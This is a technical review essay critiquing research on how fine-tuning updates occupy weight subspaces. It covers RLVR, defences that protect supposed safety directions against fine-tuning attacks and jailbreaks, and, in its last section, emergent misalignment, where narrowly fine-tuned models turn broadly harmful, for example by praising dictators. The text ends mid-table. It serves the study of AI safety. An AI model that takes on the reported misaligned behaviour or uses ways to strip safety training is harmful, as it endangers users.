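Random subspaces would overlap by 0.04, and the instruction and code updates overlap five times as much. But their signed cosine is close to zero, and every other pair of updates from unrelated data gives a similar result. Fine-tuning seems to use certain output directions whatever the data, so the overlap alone doesn't show that the two kinds of training teach something in common. An overlap between two updates is informative only if it exceeds the overlap between updates from unrelated data.

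The subspace overlap also does not distinguish real preference training from the half-swapped control. Reversing an update's sign turns each part σuvᵀ into −σuvᵀ. Since −u spans the same line as u, an update and its negative have a subspace overlap of 1, although their signed cosine is −1. This matters for preference training because swapping the answers in a pair reverses the preference being trained, and at the start of DPO it exactly negates the pair's gradient.

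The signed cosine does separate the runs. It is 0.084 between the two real runs, 0.040 between the first real run and the control, and 0.001 between the second real run and the control. The first two values are small but not negligible, since the cosine between two random 896 × 896 matrices has a standard deviation of about 0.001. The first real run and the control used the same pairs of answers, while the second real run shared only 16% of its pairs with them. The shared data may explain some of the 0.040, so the cosines don't measure the preference signal alone.

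The signed cosine is also stricter because it is high only if the updates link the same input directions to the same output directions. Altaf's subspace overlap compares only output directions and ignores their strengths. For example, two updates with the same output direction but perpendicular input directions have a subspace overlap of 1 and a signed cosine of 0.

### Updates lost to rounding

Developers usually release weights in bf16, a number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart, and a change smaller than half that gap can be lost to rounding. At Altaf's learning rate of 0.00002, a typical training step moves a weight by about 0.00002 or less. A weight of 0.02 stored in bf16 could therefore stay unchanged for the entire run, even if every step pushed it in the same direction.

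This happened in Altaf's first set of runs, where 77 to 98% of the weights never changed. He discarded those runs and repeated them with weights stored in a more precise format. Rounding also distorts small edits. When he scaled a whole update evenly to match the size of Timber's edit, storing the result in bf16 erased 88% of the change.

In released models, rounding adds a small random matrix to the measured update, which raises the threshold count but hardly affects the stable rank. Altaf simulated this error and measured what share of each update's singular values exceeded the largest one that rounding alone could produce. The share was 91 to 100% for most of the released pairs, but 78% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and much lower for two late stages of OLMo 2 1B's post-training, at 13% for preference training and 3% for reinforcement learning. In those two stages, 39% and 52% of the weights were identical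 before and after. Their threshold counts were still above 90% of the maximum, but most of the directions counted could be rounding error.

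## Whether reinforcement learning avoids the main directions of the weights

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the tokens of the better answers more likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each answer's score with the average score for answers to the same problem. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to reproduce answers that people or other models have written.

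Several teams have studied how RLVR changes the weights, and their findings sound contradictory because they describe different quantities. They report that RLVR changes few weights but nearly every direction, that it avoids the main directions of the pretrained weights, and that a single direction accounts for almost all of the gain in accuracy. Some of these quantities depend on the size of the update or on rounding as much as on direction.

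### Few changed weights but nearly full rank

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten released models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by at most 0.00001, and found that 68.5 to 96.0% of each model's weights were unchanged. The figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero was 86.0% after 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15% unchanged. Yet the update matrices from reinforcement learning were nearly full rank, averaging 99.2 to 99.8% of the maximum in the four models whose ranks they report.

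These two results are compatible. A 4,096 × 4,096 diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal has full rank, although 99.98% of its entries are zero. Strict rank is also not very informative about an update, because rounding error alone can bring it close to the maximum.

The threshold of 0.00001 misses some real changes. Released weights are usually rounded to bf16 values, which lie closer together for small weights. Below about 0.002, neighbouring values are less than 0.00001 apart, so a weight can change and still count as unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a test equivalent to checking whether the stored values are identical. By that test, 36 to 92% of the weights were unchanged in 12 models trained with RLVR, compared with 0.6 to 18.8% in three models after supervised fine-tuning.

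When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of this sparsity disappeared, so many weights that seemed unchanged had been receiving updates too small for bf16 to store. They argue that rounding only exposes how training favors certain weights, since five RLVR runs from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model changed many of the same ones. In one layer, two runs both changed 55 to 60% of the weights that either changed, compared with 37 to 47% expected by chance. But rounding would also produce some of this agreement, because all five runs started from the same weights and bf16 can store smaller updates to smaller weights.

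Reinforcement learning may not be the decisive factor either. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers the model had written itself left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that few weights change mainly when the training text is close to what the model already writes.

### Distance from the main directions of the pretrained weights

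Zhu and colleagues base their claim that RLVR "learns off-principal directions" on three measurements:

- **Rotation.** They decompose each weight matrix before and after training, keep the top k input and output directions of each version, and compute the principal angles between the old and new subspaces.
- **Spectral drift.** They take the differences between the new and old singular values, square and add them, take the square root, and divide by the Frobenius norm of the old matrix.
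- **Principal weights.** They rebuild the old matrix from its k strongest parts and mark the entries that are largest in the rebuilt version. They then count what share of the changed weights falls on marked entries.

In models based on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, RLVR barely rotated the top directions and left the singular values almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. The weights that RLVR changed were also principal weights less often than expected by chance.

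Rotation and spectral drift both depend heavily on the size of the update. For an update in any direction, the sine of the largest rotation angle is at most the update's spectral norm divided by the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th singular values, and the drift is at most the update's Frobenius norm divided by that of the original weights. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that supervised updates are often 10 to 100 times larger than those from reinforcement learning. They would therefore rotate the singular vectors and distort the spectrum more even if they pointed in random directions. A random update of the same size as the RLVR update would be a better comparison. Altaf's experiments with noise showed that even an update that ruins a model can leave its spectrum nearly intact.

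A different problem, bf16 rounding, affects the count of principal weights. Entries that are large in the rebuilt matrix tend to be large in the original, and a large weight has to move further before its bf16 value changes. A weight of 0.04 has to move by about 0.00012, but a weight of 0.005 only by about 0.000015. An update that moved every weight equally would therefore seem to avoid principal weights.

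The positions of the entries an update changes are also a poor guide to the directions it changes. Suppose a matrix's strongest part has nearly equal entries, all with the same sign. An update that adds a small constant to only the half of the entries where this part is slightly weaker would miss every principal weight, yet half of the update's energy would lie along the matrix's strongest direction.

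In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues rotated or reordered parts of two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. After training, the positions of the changed weights in those layers matched those from an ordinary run no better than chance, while other layers still matched. The researchers take this as causal evidence that the geometry of the pretrained weights steers the update. However, we should expect this result even if training changed the model's function in exactly the same way, because rotating or reordering the weights moves that change to different entries.

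Their training experiments are more convincing. When they let RLVR change only the principal half of the weights, the model learned slowly and ended up much less accurate. Training only the non-principal or small weights, about 70% of the total, closely reproduced ordinary training. PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from the top singular directions of the weights, did no better than ordinary LoRA and often collapsed at high learning rates. So RLVR seems to work poorly in the main directions, even though the measurements above don't establish how far it avoids them.

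### One direction of the update

Cai and colleagues decompose the update instead of the pretrained weights, so their "top" direction is the one in which the matrix changed most. Their test has four steps:

1. Subtract each matrix before training from the same matrix after training, and compute the SVD of the difference.
2. Keep only the strongest part, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ.
3. Multiply this part by a factor α, so that its norm equals that of the full update.
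4. Add the result to the original matrix, do the same for every other matrix, and test the model.

Across models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3, Llama 3 and GLM4, the rebuilt model averaged 99.17% of the fully trained model's accuracy. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning or distillation needed many more directions.

The paper describes this as recovering over 99% of the gains, but 99.17% is a ratio of accuracies, not of gains. One Qwen3-8B model already had 76% of its final accuracy after a tenth of its training. Still, the shortfall is under 1%, so little of the gain is missing. "One direction" also means one per matrix, and Qwen3-8B has 252 matrices in its attention heads and MLPs.

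The rescaling in step 3 matters more. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) specify the Frobenius norm in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, so α is the square root of the update's stable rank. If the strongest direction holds 4% of the energy, the stable rank is 25 and α is 5. The rebuilt model then contains this direction at five times its strength in the trained model. Ye and colleagues found that the other directions hold almost all of the energy, and say that the strongest part would be too weak to have an effect without rescaling.

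The experiment therefore shows that an amplified top direction is enough to reproduce the gain in reasoning, but not that this direction produces the gain in the trained model, where it is weaker and acts alongside thousands of others. Cai and colleagues also tried other single directions, and several of the stronger ones improved reasoning substantially. The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is also hard to interpret, because the fine-tuning update is much larger and step 3 scales one direction to the size of the whole update, which could damage the model.

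Amplifying one direction seems to have side effects. Ye and colleagues tested five models on safety, knowledge and following instructions, and the rebuilt versions usually scored lower. For Qwen2.5-7B-R1, the score on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice safety questions, fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. The researchers conclude that the weaker directions maintain these abilities. But the amplified direction must have done some damage itself, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, presumably the model that training started from, scored 78.3% without any update.

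Ye and colleagues also trained a LoRA update limited to one direction per matrix and compared it with the strongest part of a full update. The two updates' output directions were closer than their input directions, but their "Frobenius cosine similarity" was near zero, which Ye and colleagues interpret as a lack of overall correlation. As printed, their formula takes the Frobenius norm of the entry-by-entry product, whereas a cosine uses the sum of that product's entries. For a typical 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with a single direction, the printed formula gives about 0.0007 even when the matrix is compared with itself.

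### An update that fits every finding

A single update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can have all the reported properties at once. For example, if its strongest direction has a singular value of 0.01 and the rest is spread like noise with a Frobenius norm of 0.049, the strongest direction holds 4% of the update's squared Frobenius norm.

| Input of length 1 | Output change from the strongest part | Output change from the rest |
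|---|---|---|
| Along the strongest input direction | 0.01 | 0.0008 |
| In a random direction | 0.00016 | 0.0008 |

The update has full rank because of its noise-like part, but its strongest part can still produce most of the useful effect if the activations that matter for reasoning lie mostly along the update's strongest input direction. The strongest part's input and output directions can be perpendicular to the main directions of the pretrained matrix. A typical entry changes by 0.000012, which bf16 would lose for a weight of 0.02 but could record for a weight of 0.002, so many weights would appear unchanged.

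The assumption about activations is the uncertain part. Ye and colleagues describe the activations entering a layer as widely scattered, which counts against it. They instead explain the importance of the top direction by showing that each token contributes a rank-one gradient. But an average of many such gradients can have any rank, and the same calculation applies to supervised fine-tuning, where one direction isn't enough.

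### Overlap at individual training steps

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GCPO*, argue that a total over the whole of training hides short episodes in which updates do enter the main directions. They measure this directly, by projecting the update at each step:

1. Take the top k input directions and the top k output directions of the pretrained matrix.
2. Subtract the matrix at the previous step from the current one.
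3. Remove from this difference everything that reads from the top input directions or writes to the top output directions.
4. The overlap is the share of the energy removed.
5. Subtract the chance level, 1 − (1 − k/m)(1 − k/n) for an m × n matrix, and average over all matrices.

The accumulated update can easily have a low overlap with the main directions even if the overlap was high for a short part of training. Suppose that 10 of 300 equally large steps have an overlap of 50% and the others have 0.4%. If the steps point in unrelated directions, the accumulated update has an overlap of only 2%. The accumulated overlap can also be much higher than that of any single step. If each of the 300 steps puts 0.4% of its energy into the same main direction, with the same sign, and the rest into unrelated directions, the accumulated overlap is 55%.

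On average, 93.8% of the energy of each step lay outside the main directions in Qwen3-8B, and 97.7% in GLM4-9B. Yang and colleagues think this agrees with earlier evidence that updates avoid these directions. But the updates may overlap with them more than random updates would. Their training method uses k = 8, for which a random update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would have 99.6% of its energy outside the main directions. If they also measured the overlap with k = 8, it was about 16 times the chance level in Qwen3-8B and six times in GLM4-9B. The Qwen3-8B figure would match chance only if k were about 130.

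In the runs they plot, spikes in the overlap accompanied and often preceded falling accuracy. They acknowledge that this is a correlation. An unstable run could cause both the spikes and the fall in accuracy. Their GRPO runs used ten times the learning rate of the other three full-parameter methods, and GRPO lowered GLM4-9B's maths score from 66.5% to 59.4%.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers took an update from step 150 of a GRPO run that trained Qwen3-8B to call software tools. They multiplied the overlapping part by different factors and rescaled the result so that each layer's update kept its Frobenius norm. The original update gave an accuracy of 56.89%. Removing the overlapping part raised accuracy, and the more they amplified it, the further accuracy fell. Adding a change of the same norm in random directions did much less harm. They found the same dose-response pattern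 in other settings, including Qwen3-8B on maths and GLM4-9B on programming.

This is good evidence that overlap with the main directions can harm a model. But changes with equal Frobenius norms don't necessarily affect the output equally. The pretrained matrix responds most strongly to its top input directions, and real activations may often lie along them. A stricter control would use random directions that change the model's outputs by the same amount. The experiment also doesn't show whether the natural spikes were large enough to cause the declines that followed.

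Results from the GCPO training method come closer to answering this, because GCPO removes the overlap at every step. It beat LoRA of the same rank in all six combinations of model and task, by 1.2 to 4.0 percentage points, but the test sets had only 50 maths problems, 17 programming problems and 68 tool-use requests. One programming problem is worth 5.9 points, more than GCPO's gain on that task with either model. The reported variation between training runs doesn't include the uncertainty from such small test sets.

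### A mean angle between gradients

RLVR often takes several training steps on one batch of answers to save computation. By the later steps, the model differs from the version that wrote the answers. GRPO therefore weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It also uses clipping, which ignores tokens whose ratio has already moved too far in the direction that training is pushing.

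*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) examines how clipping affects the direction of the gradient. For each weight matrix, it takes the top 128 input directions of each of two gradients and averages the 128 principal angles between the subspaces they span. It then averages over matrices. The table compares several gradients with the standard clipped one.

| Gradient | Size relative to standard | Mean principal angle |
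|---|---|---|
| All answers in a single step, before the model drifts | 98% | 47.4° |
| No clipping | 20,179% | 50.7° |
| Only answers scoring below their group's average | 92% | 28.0° |
| Only answers scoring above it | 122% | 40.5° |

The paper concludes that clipping substantially changes the direction of training, and that the worse answers influence that direction more than the better ones. Unrelated gradients would give an angle much larger than 47.4°, since the mean for random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 3,584-dimensional space, the width of Qwen2.5-7B, would be about 81°. A more useful baseline would be the angle between two clipped gradients from different batches of the same run, because some of the 47.4° could come from ordinary variation between samples.

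The mean also gives all 128 directions equal weight. If the strongest direction were identical in both gradients and the other 127 were each 47.8° apart, the mean would be 47.4°. The mean would also be 47.4° if one direction were perpendicular and the others were 47.1° apart. Changing one direction from identical to perpendicular changes the mean by less than a degree, but the results on amplified top directions suggest that it could greatly affect what the model learns. The mean also ignores the gradient's size, so removing the clipping looks only slightly different from taking a single step, although it makes the gradient about 200 times larger.

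Another problem with the claim about worse answers is that principal angles ignore sign, as do the subspace overlaps between preference updates. An angle of 28.0° shows that the gradients from the worse answers and the full batch involve similar input directions, but not that they push the weights the same way along those directions. A signed cosine between the two gradients would show whether they do.

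## Whether safety training occupies its own subspace of the weights

Fine-tuning an aligned model on new data can weaken its refusals, even when the data contain nothing harmful. If safety training changed only certain directions of the weights, developers could protect those directions and let later training change the rest. Several defences are based on this idea. In the most direct tests so far, the supposed safety directions mattered for mathematics as well as for safety.

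### Defences that protect a subspace

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the difference between an aligned model's weights and an unaligned model's is "safety-related", and uses it to repair a LoRA update after training. For each matrix, V is the aligned weights minus the base weights. The method multiplies the update by C = VVᵀ/F(V) and replaces the update with the product wherever the cosine between the two is below a threshold.

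In one test of Safe LoRA, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on dialogue summaries mixed with some harmful examples raised its harmfulness score from 1.06 to 2.63, on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5. Safe LoRA brought the score down to 1.30, while a standard measure of summary quality fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%.

The alignment directions may have had little to do with this. C multiplies each output direction of V by σᵢ²/F(V), so it isn't a true projection. If V has 4,096 directions and a Frobenius norm of 5, and its strongest direction holds 4% of the energy, C multiplies that direction by 0.2 and a typical other direction by about 0.001, which nearly erases the update. When Hsu and colleagues applied C to every matrix of a model fine-tuned only on harmful data, the repaired model scored almost exactly the same as the original on harmfulness (1.055 and 1.058) and general quality (6.34 and 6.31).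 Deleting the update would have had the same result. In the test with summaries, they changed only 7 of the 64 updated matrices. Deleting the update in those seven would show whether the projection has any benefit beyond the choice of matrices.

They also tried the exact projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, and reported a harmfulness score of 1.18 after the purely harmful fine-tuning. But if V is square and has full rank, as updates from full fine-tuning nearly always do, this formula gives the identity matrix, so the projection should change nothing. Rounding error in the inverse may explain the reported effect.

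*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) takes its safety directions from activations instead of from the alignment update. It records each layer's outputs on about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses, finds the 32 strongest directions, and prevents the LoRA update from writing to them. Safe LoRA uses a different subspace and aims to keep the part of an update that lies inside it. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 23.7% of test prompts with plain LoRA, 15.7% with Safe LoRA and 3.5% with SaLoRA.

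### Equal energy, unequal effect

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR conference, tested whether such directions are specific to safety. They used five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each aligned model on maths problems, which gave a "useful" update, and separately on harmful question–answer pairs, which gave a "harmful" update. Then they filtered each update as follows:

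1. Subtract the base model's matrix from the aligned model's, and compute the SVD of the difference.
2. Write the k strongest output directions as the columns of a matrix U. The projection onto their subspace is P = UUᵀ.
3. Replace the fine-tuning update Δ with PΔ, which keeps only the part that writes to these directions.
4. Add PΔ to the aligned model, and measure its accuracy on GSM8K or its harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

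The energy-kept ratio is the share of the update that remains after the projection:

E = F(PΔ)² / F(Δ)².

Its chance level is again k divided by the number of output coordinates. As controls, Ponkshe and colleagues used k of the alignment update's own output directions, picked at random, and the top k directions of a random matrix.

The energy kept was about the same for the top alignment directions as for both controls, and about the same for useful as for harmful updates. By this measure, neither kind of fine-tuning favours the alignment directions, but the effects on behaviour differed. The table shows how much of the full update's effect remained when a quarter of the directions were kept, with "Random" as the second control.

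| Model | Accuracy gain, top | Accuracy gain, random | Harmfulness rise, top | Harmfulness rise, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |
| Average | 29% | 20% | 37% | 13% |

A typical update has a long tail of weak directions, which can explain why parts of it with equal energy have unequal effects. Suppose an update's strongest direction holds 4% of its energy and lies entirely within the top quarter of the alignment directions, while the rest of the update is spread evenly. The top quarter then holds 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.25 = 0.28 of the energy, barely above the 0.25 expected by chance. If the strongest direction produces much of the change in behaviour, the top quarter will have a much larger effect than a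 random quarter.

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top alignment directions amplify useful and harmful training alike. The averages in the table suggest that the top quarter of directions has a larger advantage over a random quarter for harmfulness (37% against 13%) than for accuracy (29% against 20%), which would fit a partly safety-specific subspace. However, the accuracy figures are rough, because a single point of accuracy on Qwen2.5 7B changes the share of the gain kept by 14 percentage points. The difference disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on a mixture of maths and harmful data. The top quarter kept 27% of the accuracy gain and 20% of the harmfulness rise, compared with 19% and 12% for a random quarter.

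### What an average overlap can miss

The second test compared whole updates with each other. Ponkshe and colleagues took the smallest number of output directions that held a chosen share of each update's energy. If Q₁ and Q₂ are orthonormal bases for two such subspaces, with k₁ and k₂ directions, the mode subspace overlap is

MSO = F(Q₁ᵀQ₂)² / min(k₁, k₂).

This is the mean squared cosine under another name, with the same chance level.

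All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance would predict. The useful and harmful updates overlapped most, and the harmful and alignment updates were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. If safety had its own subspace, we might instead expect the harmful and alignment updates to overlap most, because they change safety in opposite directions and the measure ignores sign.

The useful and harmful updates also started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, whereas the model's developer had produced the alignment update by a different and probably much longer process. Even unrelated updates can overlap well above chance, as Altaf's instruction and code updates did.

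Ponkshe and colleagues also trained their own safety-tuned models from the base models, using only safe responses, to separate safety from the broader changes that alignment training brings. The useful and safety updates overlapped most in these models. That overlap is harder to attribute to the training procedure, but the safety tuning was weak. It lowered the harmfulness score of Llama 2 7B only from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas the developer's aligned version scored 1.74. The overlaps may therefore be weak evidence about the directions that effective safety training uses.

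A more basic problem, as with attention heads, is that the average can hide a few important directions. With 200 directions in each subspace, one fully shared direction adds at most 1/200, or 0.005, to the overlap. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, it would raise the expected value from 0.098 to about 0.102. Ranking the pairs by overlap doesn't reveal these directions either. Suppose the useful and harmful updates share 60 of their 200 directions, while the harmful and alignment updates share 20. Ignoring chance overlap, the scores are 0.30 and 0.10. Five of those 20 directions could control refusal and be absent from the useful update without changing either score.

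It is plausible that safety training occupies its own subspace of the weights, since earlier work on activations found that a single direction largely controls refusal. A researcher could look for such a subspace by removing the useful update's directions from the other two updates and checking what those two still share.

The projection experiments avoid this problem because they measure behaviour. If a few strong alignment directions affected safety but not maths, removing them from an update that mixes both should reduce harmfulness and leave accuracy mostly intact. Ponkshe and colleagues tried this by replacing Δ with Δ − PΔ. Compared with removing random directions, this reduced accuracy faster and harmfulness at about the same rate, so it was worse at separating the two effects.

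Several checks support this result. In two Qwen models, general knowledge and refusals of harmless prompts stayed nearly constant under the projections, so the changes in harmfulness didn't come from the projections breaking the models or making them refuse everything. Projecting one layer at a time in Qwen2.5 1.5B didn't separate safety from maths either. The pattern was the same in a Llama 3.2 1B model safety-tuned with DPO for the study.

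The evidence shows that, in these models, the strongest output directions of the alignment update don't cleanly separate harmful training from useful training. A safety-specific part could still exist among the weaker directions or on the input side. The input side is important because whether to refuse depends on what the prompt asks. Harmful and useful updates might therefore share output directions but respond to different inputs, and the projections would miss this difference because they restrict only an update's output directions.

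### One correction for every kind of adapter

If safety training always moved the weights in the same direction, the same correction could repair any fine-tuned model. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You Snooze, You Lose* with pairs of LoRA updates for eight professional domains, such as medicine and law. They trained one update in each pair on domain data alone and the other on the same data plus safety examples. The difference between the two is the correction for that domain.

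In Qwen2.5-7B, the signed cosine between the corrections for different domains averaged only 0.028, while the cosine between an update and its own safe version averaged 0.207. Arazzi and colleagues conclude that no fixed direction can make an arbitrary update safe, but they note that a subspace spanning several domains' directions remains possible.

The cosine of 0.028 is small but far larger than chance would produce, since cosines between random matrices of these sizes have a standard deviation below 0.001. If each correction is the sum of a shared part and an unrelated part, the cosine equals the shared part's fraction of the energy, here 2.8%. As the example with 4% of the energy showed, a part that small could still matter for behaviour. Adding safety data also raised the average cosine between different domains' updates from 0.034 to 0.085, which suggests that the safety data gave the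 updates something in common.

Another problem is that each correction includes random variation from two separate training runs. Altaf's two Wikipedia runs, which differed only in their seeds, had a cosine of 0.080. The experiment therefore rules out a common direction that makes up most of every correction, but not a small common part. Training each domain's pair twice would show how high the cosine could be for the same correction.

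Different corrections to the weights can also have similar effects on activations. Arazzi and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the correction for a new update. For an update the network hadn't seen, the predicted correction moved activations on harmful prompts by 36.7 along the base model's refusal direction, compared with 6.1 on harmless questions from the same domain.

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with the alignment update. The method keeps the part of a LoRA update that both reads from and writes to the main alignment directions, and shrinks the other parts according to their energy. It was tested on two models fine-tuned on instructions mixed with some harmful examples.

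| Model | Measure | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | Safe LoRA | CSULoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful requests answered | 2.7% | 60.6% | 62.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Following instructions | 73.6% | 83.0% | 80.9% | 79.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Harmful requests answered | 2.5% | 48.9% | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Following instructions | 76.5% | 84.4% | 85.1% | 85.8% |

On Llama, CSULoRA removed the entire rise in harmful answers but kept 60% of the improvement in following instructions. This could mean that the two effects are separable, or that harmful behaviour disappears sooner than useful behaviour when an update simply gets smaller. In Ponkshe and colleagues' mixed-data experiment, even a random quarter of the directions kept somewhat more of the accuracy gain than of the harmfulness rise. Shrinking the whole LoRA update evenly to the same norm would test the second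 explanation.

The alignment subspace in CSULoRA may not be narrow, because the method aims to include 95% of the alignment update's energy. In Altaf's instruction updates, capturing even 90% of the energy required about 54% of the directions. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues call the CSULoRA subspace "only a proxy" for safety and acknowledge that it may be entangled with other learning.

The benefit was also much smaller in Arazzi and colleagues' tests. CSULoRA lowered the success rate of harmful requests only from 54.1% to 43.6%, and SaLoRA didn't lower it at all. Their own learned correction lowered the rate from 71.4% to 10.5%, though from a different starting model.

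### Directions chosen with safety data

Other recent defences look for safety directions among a layer's inputs. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, accept that safety is spread across the ordinary weights. They record each layer's inputs on harmful prompts paired with refusals, and use the principal directions of these inputs as new coordinates for the layer's weight matrix. They freeze the coefficients that most affect the model's loss on safety data and train the others.

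The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on GSM8K. The attack success rate is an average over direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

| Training | Attack success | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing frozen | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Important weights frozen, original coordinates | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| Important coefficients frozen, new coordinates | 6.9% | 39.0% |

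Most of the improvement came from choosing what to freeze. The new coordinates improved safety a little but slightly reduced accuracy. They appeared to matter more in a test on another version of Llama-2-7B, where freezing 10% of the original weights left an attack success rate of 34.0%, compared with 14.7% in the new coordinates.

Freezing 1% of the coefficients in the chat model gave an attack success rate of 6.8%, about the same as the 6.9% from freezing 10%. This could mean that a very small part of the weights is responsible for safety. But common optimisers such as Adam scale the step for each coefficient separately, so changing the coordinates can change the result of training even when nothing is frozen. Training in the new coordinates without freezing anything would distinguish between these explanations.

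*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) also works on the input side, projecting each update so that the layer's outputs on a set of harmful prompts stay nearly the same. This can protect refusals on similar prompts even if no part of the weights is used only for safety, because the new task only needs to be learnable using the remaining input directions.

*Safety at One Shot* (2026) finds that the gradients from refusal examples concentrate in a few directions, and that one example gives nearly the same subspace as a whole batch. But gradients from small batches usually have few strong directions, whatever the data. The finding would be evidence of a separate safety subspace only if gradients from other kinds of text concentrated in different directions.

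Safety training can also be steered towards particular directions, which is different from occupying them naturally. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) removes from each safety gradient the part that lies in a subspace estimated from general-capability gradients. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compares the top eight directions of safety updates with those of the model's own weights. Its similarity score is the largest entry of the 8 × 8 matrix of their dot products, and is typically below 0.1 for LoRA but above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

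The low values indicate nearly perpendicular subspaces, since the mean squared cosine is below 64 × 0.01/8 = 0.08 if every entry is below 0.1. High values are harder to interpret because the largest entry depends on the choice of basis. Two identical subspaces can score as little as 1/√8, or 0.35, if their bases differ. The contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning suggests that the location of a safety update depends on the training method. An update that avoids the model's main directions may still share directions with updates for other tasks.

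Ponkshe and colleagues found that activations on two sets of harmful prompts didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with activations on maths prompts. They think this is compatible with experiments that control refusal along a single direction, because that direction may not be exclusive to safety and may change after fine-tuning.

*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) compares categories of refusal, such as refusals over copyright and over deception, using the mean squared cosine between two-dimensional subspaces of activations. Nearly all the categories looked alike at first. After the researchers removed the directions most closely tied to the decision to refuse or comply, some pairs still overlapped strongly and others hardly at all.

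Even these corrected overlaps didn't reliably predict how intervening on one category affected another. Some pairs with high overlap barely affected each other, while some with low overlap had strong effects. The effects were often much larger in one direction than in the other, which the overlap could not predict because it is the same in both directions.

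## Whether misaligned fine-tunes share one internal cause

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then behaved harmfully on topics far from programming, and some praised dictators or recommended crimes. Broad harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset is called emergent misalignment. About 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% on a wider set of 48 questions. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

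Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. If all these datasets caused the same internal change, developers could watch for it or block it, but if the changes differ, a monitor built from one dataset could miss misalignment caused by the others.

### One direction that transfers

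Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on different harmful datasets. They computed a "misalignment direction" for each copy as the difference between its average activations with and without misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), the cosines between these directions were above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one direction from the activations at every layer lowered one model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two models with different training data and LoRA settings reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

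The transfer is stronger evidence than the cosines because it measures behaviour. But all the models started from the same checkpoint, so the result doesn't show that separately pre-trained models would converge.

One of the fine-tunes used a rank-one adapter, an update with a single output direction. That direction had a cosine of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction, which means that 0.16% of its squared length lies along the misalignment direction. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 0.014, so 0.04 is slightly more than chance would usually produce.

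The two directions nevertheless had similar effects in later layers, where the cosine between the changes they caused reached 0.42 by layer 40 of 48. This can happen if later layers respond to both directions in the same way. Suppose that two perpendicular signals of length 1 each cause later layers to add the same vector, of length 0.85 and perpendicular to both. The dot product of the two resulting changes is 0.72 and each has a squared length of 1.72, so their cosine is 0.42. A cosine at one layer therefore doesn't measure how similarly later layers respond to the two signals.

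Though small, the overlap may have contributed to the misalignment. When Soligo and colleagues removed the misalignment direction from the adapter's update, the share of misaligned answers fell from 17% to 13%.

### Datasets whose directions disagree

The high cosines came from datasets with a similar format. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted misalignment directions from Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B models fine-tuned on a wider range of data. They also changed the format of some datasets while keeping the content. The "aesthetic" dataset contains unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

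| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine over layers |
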